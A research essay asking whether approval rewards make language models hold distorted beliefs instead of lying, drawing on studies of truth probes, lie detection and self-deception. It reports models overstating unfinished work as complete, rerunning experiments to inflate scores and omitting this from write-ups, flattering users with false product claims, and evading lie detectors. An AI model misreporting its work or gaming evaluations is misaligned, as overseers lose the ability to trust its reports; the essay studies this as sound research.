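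The truth serum also suits a group of people better than repeated responses from one model. Prelec's respondents are separate people, so a 70–30 split on whether keeping elephants in zoos is wrong shows that they disagree. If 45 of 64 responses from one model call it wrong and 19 call it acceptable, the more likely explanation is that the model has no settled view. In theory, the serum rewards each response for reporting whichever view it reached. The honest answer would be "I'm undecided", but the serum can't reward that unless the question offers it as an option.

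### Agreement is weak evidence of truth

A crowd can be more accurate than its members because their different mistakes partly cancel out. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether this works for language models. They asked five open models questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasting, 25 times each, and combined the answers in five ways, including a majority vote. No method was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On 100 forecasting questions, all five methods performed at chance level.

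One of the five methods picks the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted, the same comparison used in the truth serum's information score. This method can be right when the majority is wrong. Suppose 80% of respondents think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict that 95% will agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but predict that 80% will answer Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92%, but only 80% choose it, so the method correctly rejects it.

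The method of choosing the surprisingly popular answer depends on a minority who know the right answer and foresee the majority's mistake. The models rarely included such a minority. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the opposite of the method's answer was right 80% of the time. On the other question sets, the opposite was right about half the time, so an answer's surprising popularity was not a reliable guide to whether it was true.

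When several of the models missed the same problem on a standard mathematics test, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Shared knowledge can't explain all of this overlap. When models were given random strings of characters and told to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs still agreed more than chance would predict, with correlations of up to 0.35.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports more encouraging results for reasoning problems. It finds that agreement among independently trained models can identify correct solutions better than models trained to grade each step of the reasoning. It attributes this to the models' errors being sufficiently unrelated, so both papers treat unrelated errors as the key condition. Repeated answers from one model are the least likely to meet this condition. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that raising the randomness of a model's answers from a moderate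 to a high setting changed its most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

### Honest reports of mistaken beliefs

Shared mistakes matter less if the aim is honesty rather than truthfulness. If a model sincerely believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, gives that answer in all 64 responses, and predicts each time that the other responses will agree, every score is zero and GRPO changes nothing. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve such an error. Their accuracy gains came on questions where the model mostly knew the answer but abandoned it under pressure.

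It matters more if earlier training has distorted the belief. Suppose approval rewards have raised a model's estimate of how often new restaurants succeed, because users like encouraging answers. All 64 responses start from the inflated estimate, so the serum rewards them for reporting it. The serum can't distinguish this sincere misreport from an honest report of a sound estimate.

A user's opinion could cause the same problem within a single conversation. The theory assumes that a model first reaches its own answer, then either reports it or repeats the user's. In some responses, the reasoning did support one answer while the final line gave the opposite. But the truth-seeking study found that a user's opinion can also change which considerations appear in the reasoning. The model's own answer has then already moved towards the user's, and the serum treats the response as honest.

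Using different models instead of copies would help only if they didn't share the distortion. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and their judges may well have similar tastes. If they all believed the same flattering falsehood, that falsehood would help Qiu and colleagues' expert predict their answers, and so earn a high score.

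## Why might distorted beliefs collect where nobody checks?

An honesty reward compares what a model says with what it believes, so training can raise the score by changing either one. Suppose a model thinks a new restaurant has a 40% chance of lasting five years but tells hopeful owners 70%, because they rate that answer higher. A developer who penalises the mismatch wants the model to start saying 40%, but the mismatch would also disappear if the model came to believe 70%.

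If the developer has records of how many restaurants survived, the model will also lose points for believing 70%. Without such records, nothing in training corrects the belief to fit the evidence. A model could therefore end up with accurate beliefs on the questions its developer checks and pleasing beliefs on the rest, and report all of them honestly.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that distortion collects on unchecked questions could mean any of these:

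- *Displacement*: checking some questions pushes distortion into the others.
- *Local growth*: distortion increases on unchecked questions because judges reward pleasing answers there, and it would do so even if the developer checked nothing else.
- *Spread*: distortion that a model learns on unchecked questions carries over to questions with known answers.

They predict different results when a developer changes the training:

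| Claim | The developer adds checks on facts | The developer adds approval rewards on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Opinions become more distorted | No prediction |
| Local growth | Opinions stay as they were | Opinions become more distorted |
| Spread | Checked facts hold up better than similar facts without a check | Beliefs about facts become less accurate too |

Displacement needs some link between the questions. One possible link is a judge who wants an answer to be encouraging overall, but cares less about each extra bit of encouragement. Suppose an answer inflates a restaurant's sales forecast by *f* points and an opinion of its menu by *o* points, and earns

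30(f + o) − ½(f + o)² − ½f² − ½o²

The first term represents the judge's liking for encouragement, and the second makes further encouragement add less to the score. The last two represent the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point. The best-scoring answer inflates both the sales forecast and the opinion by 10 points. If a check then holds the forecast to the right figure, the best-scoring answer inflates the opinion by 15. The check moves some of the distortion into the opinion, but the total falls from 20 points to 15. Without the second term, the best-scoring answer inflates the opinion by 30 points whether or not anyone checks the forecast, so the check doesn't move any distortion.

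Distorted beliefs can grow where nobody checks if the judge simply prefers pleasing answers. *Position* (2026) points out that users say honesty is among the qualities they value most in AI, yet reward the opposite when they rate answers in the moment. It concludes that progress on honesty has come from working against those ratings. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training for user satisfaction raised the rate of unsupported positive claims from 21% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown. This is good evidence about what models say, but it doesn't show that their beliefs changed.

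The evidence that dishonesty spreads is mixed. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) predicts that a model that learns to misreport its preferences may also report its other states less faithfully. But *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* (Africa and Pfau, 2026) found that training models on their own false reasoning only weakly affected unrelated kinds of dishonesty. Both works concern dishonesty, which could spread without changing what a model believes.

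### How a pleasing belief could pay

These scores are invented. A restaurant owner asks about the restaurant's chances over the next five years. The candid answer, 40%, earns 6 points from a judge who likes encouragement, while the pleasing answer, 70%, earns 10. If the developer catches the model contradicting its own belief, for instance by asking the same question in a neutral setting, the model loses 10 points. In the last column, the developer also scores related questions with known answers, and a model without an accurate belief loses 5 points on them.

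| What the model does | No lie detection | The developer catches 70% of lies | The developer catches 70% of lies and scores related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 40% and believes it | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Says 70% but believes 40% | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Says 70% and believes it | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Says 70% with no settled belief | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Without lie detection, a lie, a distorted belief and an improvised answer all score the same. Detection removes the advantage of lying, but a model that believes the pleasing answer or has no view still benefits from giving it. A developer who watched only the detector would see the lies disappear and might conclude that the model had become candid. Candour scores best only if the developer both detects lies and scores related questions. If the developer only scored related questions, lying would score best, at 10.

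Let *g* be the extra approval for the pleasing answer, *d* the chance of detecting a lie, *P* the penalty for a detected lie, and *L* the loss on related questions from holding a false belief. Believing the pleasing answer scores better than candour if *L* < *g*, and better than lying if *L* < *dP*. In the example, *g* is 4 and *dP* is 7, so believing it scores best if *L* is below 4. A distorted belief therefore scores best when the developer penalises insincerity and the belief has few consequences that anyone checks.

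A distorted belief would score well under these conditions, but training may not produce one. A third condition is that changing the belief must be an easier adjustment than the alternatives, because reinforcement learning makes small changes from wherever the model starts. A model that has learned from human writing how to tailor an answer to its listener may just do more of that, and it may learn to hide its lies from the detector. The belief is more likely to change if the model uses a single internal estimate both for its own calculations and for what it tells owners, because training that raises the stated number then raises the estimate too.

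The conditions also don't separate a distorted belief from the lack of a settled one, since both scored the same in every column.

### Honest only where training can verify

The best-known description of a model with this pattern comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-writers published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains increasingly capable models. Its researchers can't tell whether an early model is committed to honesty or has learned to be honest only about what they can check. They also wonder whether the model sometimes lies to itself.

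By spring 2027 in the story, a later model called Agent-3 is only "honest about things the training process can verify." It passes the company's honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks, where researchers can easily tell honest answers from dishonest ones and train the model accordingly. On philosophical questions, it still says what users want to hear instead of what it thinks, "assuming it even has" a view. On politics, it repeats the median position of news sources and educated elites, unless it knows the user disagrees, in which case it takes the user's side.

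Earlier models in the story also flattered people, and honesty training reduced the flattery where researchers could check the answers. Nothing suggests that those checks made Agent-3's political answers worse, so this isn't displacement. Most of the passage also describes lying or having no view, not a distorted belief.

The scenario does include one distorted belief, about honesty. As OpenBrain trains the model to complete long tasks, the model's idea of dishonesty narrows. It no longer counts convenient phrasing as dishonest, or claims that it isn't sure are true or false. Such a model could sincerely say that it had been honest. It could also keep to its own rule by never working out whether a pleasing claim was true, which is another way training can favour having no settled belief.

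The writers call this part of the scenario their "best-guess speculation". It plausibly explains how such a model could arise, but gives no evidence that one will.

### Selection without any change of mind

In an online discussion of Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), a commenter argued that distorted beliefs could remain a problem even if every AI system said what it believed. The heads of tobacco companies believe their work is morally justified, and soldiers on both sides of a battle believe their cause is just. Many are sincere, though some may be cynics. A person who thought cigarettes indefensible would be unlikely to end up running a tobacco company, so the job tends to go to people with the convenient belief.

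The same could happen to models even if training changes none of their beliefs. Suppose a company builds ten versions of a model, and their estimates of a new restaurant's chance of success vary randomly between 30% and 50%. If the company releases the version that users like best, its estimate will probably be near 50%. An honesty test can't prevent this, because all ten versions report their estimates honestly.

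A reply in the same discussion suggested that self-deception would be much easier to handle than dishonesty. If an honest system were convinced that a bad goal was justified, people would find out and could give it less power or stop using it. This seems right for beliefs that most people would recognise as bad, but it is less reassuring for flattering beliefs, because the people hearing them may want them to be true.

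### What self-deception does for people

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* lists three signs Trivers identified that can give a liar away: nervousness, a rehearsed manner that comes from trying to suppress it, and the mental effort of hiding the truth while inventing a plausible falsehood. People who believe the falsehood don't show these signs. They may also face milder punishment if others discover the truth, and they can display more confidence than the facts warrant. That confidence can help them because, according to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the psychologist Cameron Anderson showed in 2012 that others see overconfident people as more competent.

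A language model doesn't look nervous when it lies, but developers can look for other signs of a lie by reading its reasoning or applying a truth probe. They may well treat a lie more severely than an honest mistake. Better lie detection could therefore reward a model for holding a distorted belief, for roughly the reasons that von Hippel and Trivers give for people. The comparison is weaker for the mental effort of lying, which affects a model's score only if training penalises long reasoning.

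#### Debaters who persuaded themselves

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) tested whether people come to believe what they have to argue. They studied 473 debaters and 19 motions at four international competitions. Such competitions assign sides at random, so any difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment.

Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare after learning the motion and their side. Just before speaking, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side or the other. For example, when debating whether to regret the introduction of free movement in the EU, they estimated the probability that over 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Debaters also estimated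 the chance that a given side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. Because their own debate was excluded, this measured their confidence in the case rather than in themselves.

The researchers paid for accuracy with a version of the Brier score. Before debaters knew their sides, the two groups' factual beliefs were the same. After the preparation, each side leaned towards its own case:

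| Gap between the two sides before the debate (percentage points) | Facts | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| All debaters | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Less experienced debaters | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| More experienced debaters | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| €5 prize for accuracy (online competitions only) | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| €50 prize for accuracy (online competitions only) | 8.1 | 5.0 |

Experience had a statistically significant effect on factual beliefs, but neither effect of the larger prize was significant. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't clearly narrow either gap, and most of the distortion in factual beliefs remained the next day.

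The result counts against the idea that distortion collects only where nobody checks, because these questions had answers and debaters could win money for accuracy. But the payments were a weak check. Debaters lost on average only about 19 cents from a €5 prize and €2 from a €50 one, compared with the competition's adjudicators, who answered the same questions without having a side to argue. A model in training receives far more corrections. Experienced debaters showed less distortion, which might mean that repeated correction works on factual beliefs. However, experience was not randomly assigned, and it made no difference to confidence in the case, even though debaters regularly find out who won.

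The study also found no evidence of displacement, where distortion moves from one kind of belief to another. If this had happened, motions with less distortion about facts should have had more distortion in confidence. The correlation was close to zero (0.04), though 19 motions are too few to rule out a modest link.

Part of the explanation is that debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and didn't fully allow for having looked harder on that side. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 14% of the gap on facts and 44% of the gap in confidence. A model could make the same error if training rewards reasoning that supports a pleasing answer, because it may then draw its conclusion from a biased list of considerations. This could distort its belief even if nobody penalised lying.

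Von Hippel and Trivers's theory also requires that believing one's case helps persuade others. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side got slightly higher marks from the adjudicators, but the result was only marginally significant. Schwardmann and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish self-deception that serves a purpose from a by-product of preparing an argument.

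### What a false belief costs

Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, accepts the theory for cases where an audience is trying to detect lies. In other cases, he argues, a false belief is a bad way to change behaviour. His example is someone who keeps dressing too warmly. Altering their thermometer to read too high could correct this, but so could a new rule about when to put on a sweater. The altered thermometer would also mislead them about everything else that depends on the temperature. If it read 35°F when the air was at 30°F, they would leave their potted plants outside to freeze.

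Many of a model's answers can depend on its estimate of how often restaurants survive. In a city where 200 restaurants open every year, about 80 of those that opened five years ago should still be trading if the five-year survival rate is 40%, and about 140 if it is 70%. A business register can show the actual number. A developer who scores the model's estimate of that number also puts pressure on its belief about survival to be accurate, without ever scoring what the model tells owners.

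The main argument against this worry is that beliefs depend on one another, so accuracy on checked questions should limit distortion in beliefs about unchecked ones. If lies go undetected, Pinker's reasoning implies that training will change what the model tells owners but not its estimate, since changing what it says does no harm elsewhere.

How well the restraint works depends on how closely a model's beliefs are connected. Smolin and Wilder could predict many of a strong model's outputs about a case from a single hidden number, which suggests that distorting one answer would affect others. But in the truth-seeking study, training a model on one measure often failed to improve its results on another, so accuracy in one area may do little to improve accuracy in others.

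Pinker also mentions an exception. If only one decision uses a piece of information, the two can merge into a reflex, and the system no longer needs to represent the information separately. Distorting a belief with few consequences has little effect on other answers, but a model may not need the belief at all. If a model only has to produce a pleasing sentence about elephants in zoos, it could learn the sentence without forming a view. Distorted beliefs seem most likely where many unchecked answers depend on the same estimate and hardly any checked ones do.

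Pinker reserves the word "self-deception" for a system that holds both an accurate and a false representation, where the part with the accurate one controls what the other part receives. A model with a single inflated estimate would simply be biased. The difference matters for detection because a probe might recover an accurate estimate that the model still holds, but not one that training has overwritten.

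### Beliefs that can stand apart

Checking the answers to some questions limits distortion in some beliefs much more than in others, and it limits distortion in long-range forecasts only partly. Suppose the evidence suggests that an industry will grow by 3% a year, but investors prefer to hear 4%. After one year the two forecasts differ by about 1%, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. After twenty years, one implies total growth of 81% and the other 119%. A distortion small enough to survive short-range checks can therefore become a large error in a twenty-year forecast.

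Value judgements are less closely connected to anything checkable. A model could know exactly how long elephants live in zoos and how often they fall ill, and still give their suffering less weight because zoo visitors rate that answer higher. Moral judgements constrain one another, since a model that condemns keeping elephants will struggle to defend keeping dolphins, but approval could shift them all together without making them inconsistent. Distortion is also harder to define here, because no body of evidence determines the right weight. The nearest substitute for a right answer is probably the judgement the model would have reached without the approval reward.

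A model's beliefs about itself, especially about its motives, can also be disconnected from the rest of what it believes and does. A coding model could be right about every command it ran but wrong about why it kept an old function, because no later result depends on the reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it adds numbers shows that a model can do a task accurately without describing its method accurately. The model probably learned that account from human explanations of arithmetic, not from a reward for pleasing anyone, and it may have had no belief about its method.

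## Do models come to believe what they are rewarded for saying?

A coding model that reports a half-finished job as complete could be lying, mistaken, or just writing the kind of sentence that usually ends such a report. Ryan Greenblatt describes many such reports in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), mostly from long projects with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models skipped the harder parts of tasks, claimed to have finished, and played down what was missing. One model ran a script that printed errors and failed to set up some machines, then reported that the task was done. These problems were most common on large tasks and on work that a program can't easily check. Greenblatt suspects that grading during training rewarded such work for looking complete.

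When Greenblatt asked whether the model had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. This doesn't show that the model had known all along, because the question may have prompted it to compare its work with the instructions for the first time. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the same kind of objection to another experiment, which compared a model's answer with its later answer to a simpler question. The later answer shows what the model favours after reading the simpler question, not what it believed when it gave the first answer.

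Greenblatt says it is hard to tell whether Opus 4.5 believes its excuses. The model sometimes blamed time constraints that didn't exist and, when questioned, agreed that it had been looking for a reason to stop. Greenblatt gives this admission little more weight than another AI's reading of the same transcript. Some false reports are probably sincere, because a model that continues a project may read an earlier model's overstated write-up and believe it.

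Transcripts of a model's work are better evidence. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Neither came close to a recent human method. Both then reran almost identical experiments, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

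This looks more like dishonesty than anything in Greenblatt's account, because the models recorded the problem before they wrote their reports. But Owen and Bye say the reports weren't directly untrue, and they leave open whether the cause was cheating, confusion or incoherence. A model can note a problem in a long transcript and later fail to take it into account. Neither source compares a model's beliefs before and after training, so neither can show that a reward changed them.

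### Training under a biased judge

That comparison is possible when researchers know both the judge's bias and the right answers. In *Tall Tales* (2023), Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues used questions about short passages. They trained a judge model on correct labels for most subjects but flipped the labels for every question about fruit, so the judge tended to approve false answers about fruit. They then trained several language models on the judge's verdicts, some by reinforcement learning and others by having them imitate the answers it approved. The models learned to give false answers about fruit.

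To test whether a model believed its answers, the researchers changed the passage. Suppose the question is whether apples contain a lot of potassium:

| Answer if the passage says they do | Answer if the passage says they don't | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | "No" | The model is honest |
| "No" | "Yes" | The model is lying |
| "Yes" | "Yes" | Unclear |

A model can contradict both passages only if its answer depends on their content. Hofstätter and colleagues report many examples of the lying pattern, but only anecdotally, and the example they print is muddled. After a passage stating that apples are high in potassium, they asked a trained GPT-3.5 whether apples have low potassium. It replied, "No, apples are not a good source of potassium." The "no" agrees with the passage, but the rest of the answer contradicts it. A model could also produce the pattern by learning to negate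 any passage about fruit, without believing anything about apples.

The trained GPT-3.5 answered that bananas are green whether the passage called them yellow or green, so the researchers looked at its choices instead. When asked to suggest a fruit to paint for a child whose favourite colour was yellow, it chose an apple over a banana, which fits its false answer that bananas are green. But when asked to add a splash of yellow to a still life, it chose the banana. A model with a settled belief about the colour of bananas should have chosen the banana both times or neither time. Two questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but this looks more like the lack of a settled belief than a consistent lie or a changed belief.

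*Machine Bullshit* is more systematic and is the closest existing study to a direct test. Its models worked as shopping assistants with private information about the cheapest product. In some cases this information included whether the product had the feature the customer wanted, and in others it did not. Training for customer satisfaction made the models falsely claim the feature more often, even when they had been told that the product lacked it. Llama-3-8B claimed that such products had the feature 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards.

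To measure what the model believed, the researchers asked a separate multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability the model gave to each option. They then computed a "Bullshit Index", which shows how little the model's claims depend on that probability:

index = 1 − |correlation between internal probability and claim|

Suppose an assistant claims the feature for half of its products. Its internal probability averages 70% for those products and 30% for the others, with an overall standard deviation of 25 points. The correlation is then 0.8 and the index is 0.2. If training makes it claim the feature for 90% of products, and the two averages become 51% and 41%, the correlation falls to 0.12 and the index rises to 0.88. A consistent liar would have an index close to 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs by contradicting them.

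The index rose by about 0.29 in the experiment, but this alone doesn't rule out a change in belief. The index would also be high if training had raised every internal probability to about 85% and turned every claim into a "yes", because the claims and probabilities would then hardly correlate. Stronger evidence against a change in belief is that positive claims also became much more common when the internal probability was low. *Machine Bullshit* concludes that the models became less committed to reporting the truth more than they became confused about it.

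So this experiment is mostly evidence against the model's beliefs having changed. Its false claims look like lies or indifference to the truth in cases where the information it was given showed that the feature was missing. When the information didn't mention the feature, the model probably had no belief to misreport. But these beliefs were easy to keep accurate, because the model could reread the fact in its instructions every time. By contrast, the model has to store an estimate of how often restaurants survive in its own parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), so further training can alter it.

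### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

Training can also change the arguments a model gives, which might change its conclusions. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied this with choices that often have no right answer. They rewarded one copy of Llama 3 8B for recommending a larger payment later over a smaller one now, and another copy for the reverse. Then they gave each copy written principles that favoured the opposite choice. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and increasingly twisted them to support the rewarded choice.

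An AI judge rated, on a five-point scale, how strained the reasoning was. One of the researchers independently rated 50 answers and came within one point of the judge on 46. The main version of the prompt may have encouraged the effect, because it asked the model to give its verdict before working through the principles. Without that request, strained reasoning usually still increased during training, but less smoothly.

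The two copies made opposite recommendations and each gave arguments for its own, so the arguments depended on the reward. This is consistent with a sincere change of view, in which a model that has come to value patience interprets every principle accordingly. It is equally consistent with a model that has learned which option to recommend and fills in reasons without holding a view. Howe and Carroll looked only at the text, which isn't enough to tell these two cases apart.

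Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied the internal activity of models that had not been given any special reward. They asked three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. They called the reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer, and studied cases in which the written reasoning never mentioned the hint. A probe of the model's internal activity could predict the switch before the model wrote any reasoning.

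A second probe was used to predict which answer the hint had favoured. Its accuracy was high at the start of the reasoning, fell to about chance in the middle, and recovered towards the end. In two of the three models, it was above 86% at the end.

A model that switched its answer before writing any reasoning may have sincerely changed its mind, since an expert's opinion is evidence. The early switch therefore doesn't show that the model lied about what it believed. The second probe worked even when the final answer didn't follow the hint, so it detects whether the model has a record of the hint rather than whether it accepted the hint. Hints changed answers most often on common-sense questions, where many models may have had no settled answer to give up. Models most often kept their own answers on algebra problems.

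The last section mentioned an experiment that trained models on their own false reasoning. One of its probe results should be interpreted with similar care. The researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model guess a blogger's gender from a post and argue for its guess, then picked out 34 answers that were persuasive but wrong. A probe that read the model's activity before the model began to reason identified the right gender for 74% of them.

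With only 34 cases, the statistical margin runs from about 57% to 85%, compared with 50% for chance. The researchers had also trained the probe on the bloggers' real genders, so it shows that the model's activity contained useful clues but not that the model had drawn the right conclusion from them. The reading came from the model before it trained on those answers, so it can't show that a true belief survived training. After training, the model gave somewhat more dishonest answers about topics censored in China but didn't lie more on Ren and colleagues' pressure test. The result is weak evidence of lying and fits equally well with a model that failed to use the clues it had.

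### Beliefs that researchers installed

More convincing cases of changed belief come from experiments that tried to install a belief. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, recorded a model's internal activity as it prepared to write a haiku about a quark. Ou then added part of that activity while the model read a request for a haiku about a cellphone. The model reasoned about quarks and wrote a quark haiku, and when asked to quote the request, it quoted a request for a quark haiku. Across six models and eight pairs of topics, the quotation named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations.

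Even with an added sentence naming the real topic, the models wrote a haiku purely about that topic in only about 3% of cases. In 29% of its reasoning after a warning, one model explained the conflict with a story about the user, for instance that the user had asked for one topic and then corrected the request to the other. In the rest, it usually just asserted the injected topic.

In most of these cases the quotation, the reasoning and the haiku all agreed, so the model was sincerely misreporting its request. In a few, the model reasoned that the user probably wanted the real topic but wrote about the injected one anyway, which is harder to describe as a coherent belief. A direct edit to the model's activity caused both kinds of error, with no reward involved. The result shows that a model can hold and defend a false belief even when the correct information is in its context, but it doesn't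 measure how often training produces such beliefs.

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* installs a false fact more permanently, by training a model on invented documents that treat the fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that this worked best when the documents were consistent with one another and stated the fact directly, and that the apparent credibility of their sources mattered much less. If rewards act similarly, a consistently flattering judge might distort a model's beliefs even if it is clearly not an expert, but nobody has tested this.

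The best evidence that training a model to say things can change its beliefs comes from *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. Researchers wrote replies to everyday events, such as a late bus, in the voice of someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as that they are incapable. They trained ten open models on these replies and then gave them a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each question offered six replies, one for each of six beliefs. On the parts of the questionnaire that went beyond immediate reactions, such as how the model explained events or coped with them, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, compared with 17% before training.

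The change also affected unrelated tasks. Models that had learned to react as if they were incapable answered "I don't know" to factual questions three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, even when they could answer correctly. These answers could be sincere misreports of what the models know. Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same events didn't produce the shift on the questionnaire.

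The effect also depended on how the researchers presented the sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B, choices of the trained belief rose by 22 points when the model learned the sentences as its own replies, 16.5 points when they appeared as another person's thoughts, and 11 points when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own replies, so this result is directly relevant to approval rewards.

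The comparison is weaker because the models imitated hundreds of replies that all expressed one belief, whereas a reward only selects among answers the model already gives. It is also weaker because the installed beliefs were about the model itself, and few facts could have contradicted them. The models may have learned to play a gloomy or confident character, although the shift persisted when the researchers assigned them a different role. The study makes it plausible that rewarding a model's statements could change its beliefs, particularly about itself.

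### Why a probe can fail after training

If a truth probe fitted before training gives different results afterwards, the model's beliefs may have changed, or training may have changed only how the model stores information. Suppose a model's activity at some point consists of two numbers. Before training, the first is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, and the second is unrelated to truth. After training, they have swapped roles. The old probe still reads the first number, so it now performs at chance, even though the model distinguishes true statements from false ones as well as it did before.

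*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that the performance of probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further training steps. To repair them, the researchers ran the same inputs through the earlier and later versions of the model and fitted a formula that rotates, stretches and shifts one set of activations to match the other. This restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Further training doesn't always cause this loss. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites evidence that probes fitted to a base model often still work after the model has learned to follow instructions.

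Translation could hide the change a researcher is looking for. Suppose a model used to treat "most new restaurants survive five years" as false and now treats it as true. If that sentence is among the inputs used to fit the translation, the resulting formula may turn the new reading back into the old one. The researcher should therefore fit the translation on unrelated text.

Another option is to fit a new probe after training. If the new probe fails, the information is probably gone, or is at least stored in a form that such a simple classifier can't detect. If it succeeds, the model still holds information from which the truth can be worked out, but it may not believe that truth. For example, a model might come to believe that 70% of restaurants survive while still storing the number of closures in a dozen cities, which implies 40%. A probe trained on correct answers could learn to use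 the closures. Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models, whose puzzles a probe could still rank, pose a similar problem.

The timing of the measurement also matters. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand in several equivalent ways, for example six. They then continued training on text that used only three of the six. The models soon stopped producing the other three expansions but could still interpret them in text. That ability began to fade only after many times more training.

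The time until the model stopped using the old expansions was inversely proportional to the size of the training steps, while the time until it stopped understanding them was inversely proportional to the square of the step size. Halving the step size would therefore double the first time and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower loss of understanding to random drift that builds up over many updates. A penalty for moving away from the original parameters delayed or prevented this loss. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning limits changes to a model's answers, not its parameters, so it may not protect the model's internals as well.

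Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in a model trained on two languages and then on only one, but they didn't study beliefs or rewards. If approval training followed the same course, a model would at first tell owners 70% while its internal estimate stayed at 40%. With much longer training, that internal estimate might fade. But Luo and colleagues observed the loss of information, not its replacement by something false, so the model would be more likely to end up with no settled belief than to believe 70%.

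### A more direct test

None of these experiments rewards a model for pleasing answers to questions it can answer from memory, then checks whether its estimates have changed. A researcher could do this using questions whose answers the researcher knows but leaves out of the reward.

Business survival would be a good subject because public registers record it. The researcher would first ask a model many times, in neutral terms, how often different kinds of business last five years, and keep the kinds for which its answers are stable and roughly right. Without this step, training might seem to distort a belief the model never had. The researcher would then pair similar kinds of business, such as bakeries and restaurants, and pick one from each pair at random. In training, the model's estimates for the picked kinds would earn a reward checked against actual survival rates. For the others, a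 judge would score what the model tells hopeful owners and would prefer encouraging answers.

Random assignment makes the reward the only systematic difference between the two sets. Other groups of models could receive only the checks, only the approval rewards, or neither, which would help separate displacement, local growth and spread. Another group could have a judge who prefers caution. If estimates rise under the encouraging judge and fall under the cautious one, the judges' preferences must be the cause, because both groups received the same amount of training.

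After training, the researcher would compare the model's statements with choices in which there is no owner to please. Suppose the model manages a fund that can buy two contracts for 50 cents each. One pays a dollar if a new restaurant is still open in five years, and the other pays a dollar if it has closed. A model that puts survival at 40% should buy only the second, and a model that puts it at 70% should buy only the first:

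| | Tells an owner | Answers in neutral terms | Contract that pays if open | Contract that pays if closed | Probe on "most new restaurants survive five years" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 70% | 40% | Declines | Buys | False |
| Changed belief | 70% | 70% | Buys | Declines | True |
| No settled belief | 70% | Varies | Varies | Varies | No stable reading |
| A general habit of encouragement | 70% | 70% | Buys | Buys | Could be either |

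The second contract tests for the last case. A model that has simply become agreeable about business ventures might say 70% in every setting and buy the first contract, which would look like a changed belief. If it also buys the second, no single estimate can explain both purchases.

The probe would need its own checks, which could follow those in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026). Its researchers fitted truth probes on 1,600 examples from four datasets and kept only those that separated true from false almost perfectly. They trained each probe on three of the four subjects and tested it on the fourth. To look for drift, they then applied the unchanged probes to later versions of the model under several prompts. In the restaurant experiment, the researcher could add plain facts that no reward touched, such as the capitals of countries. If the probe fails on capitals after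 the reward training, its output on restaurants is little evidence of what the model believes. If it still works on capitals but its output on restaurants has changed, the case for a changed belief is much stronger.

The researcher should repeat all these measurements throughout training. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that statements could change long before anything else, so a test that ended early might find only lies and miss a later change in belief. It would also help to vary how closely the checked questions relate to the unchecked ones, from close (how many restaurants a city will have in five years) to distant (the capitals of countries).

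Even a clear result would apply only to facts. For a value judgement, such as how much weight an elephant's suffering deserves, the researcher could train models under judges with opposite preferences and check whether their choices in unrelated tasks, such as dividing a zoo's budget, had diverged. Divergence would show that approval had changed the models' values, but not which values were closer to the truth.
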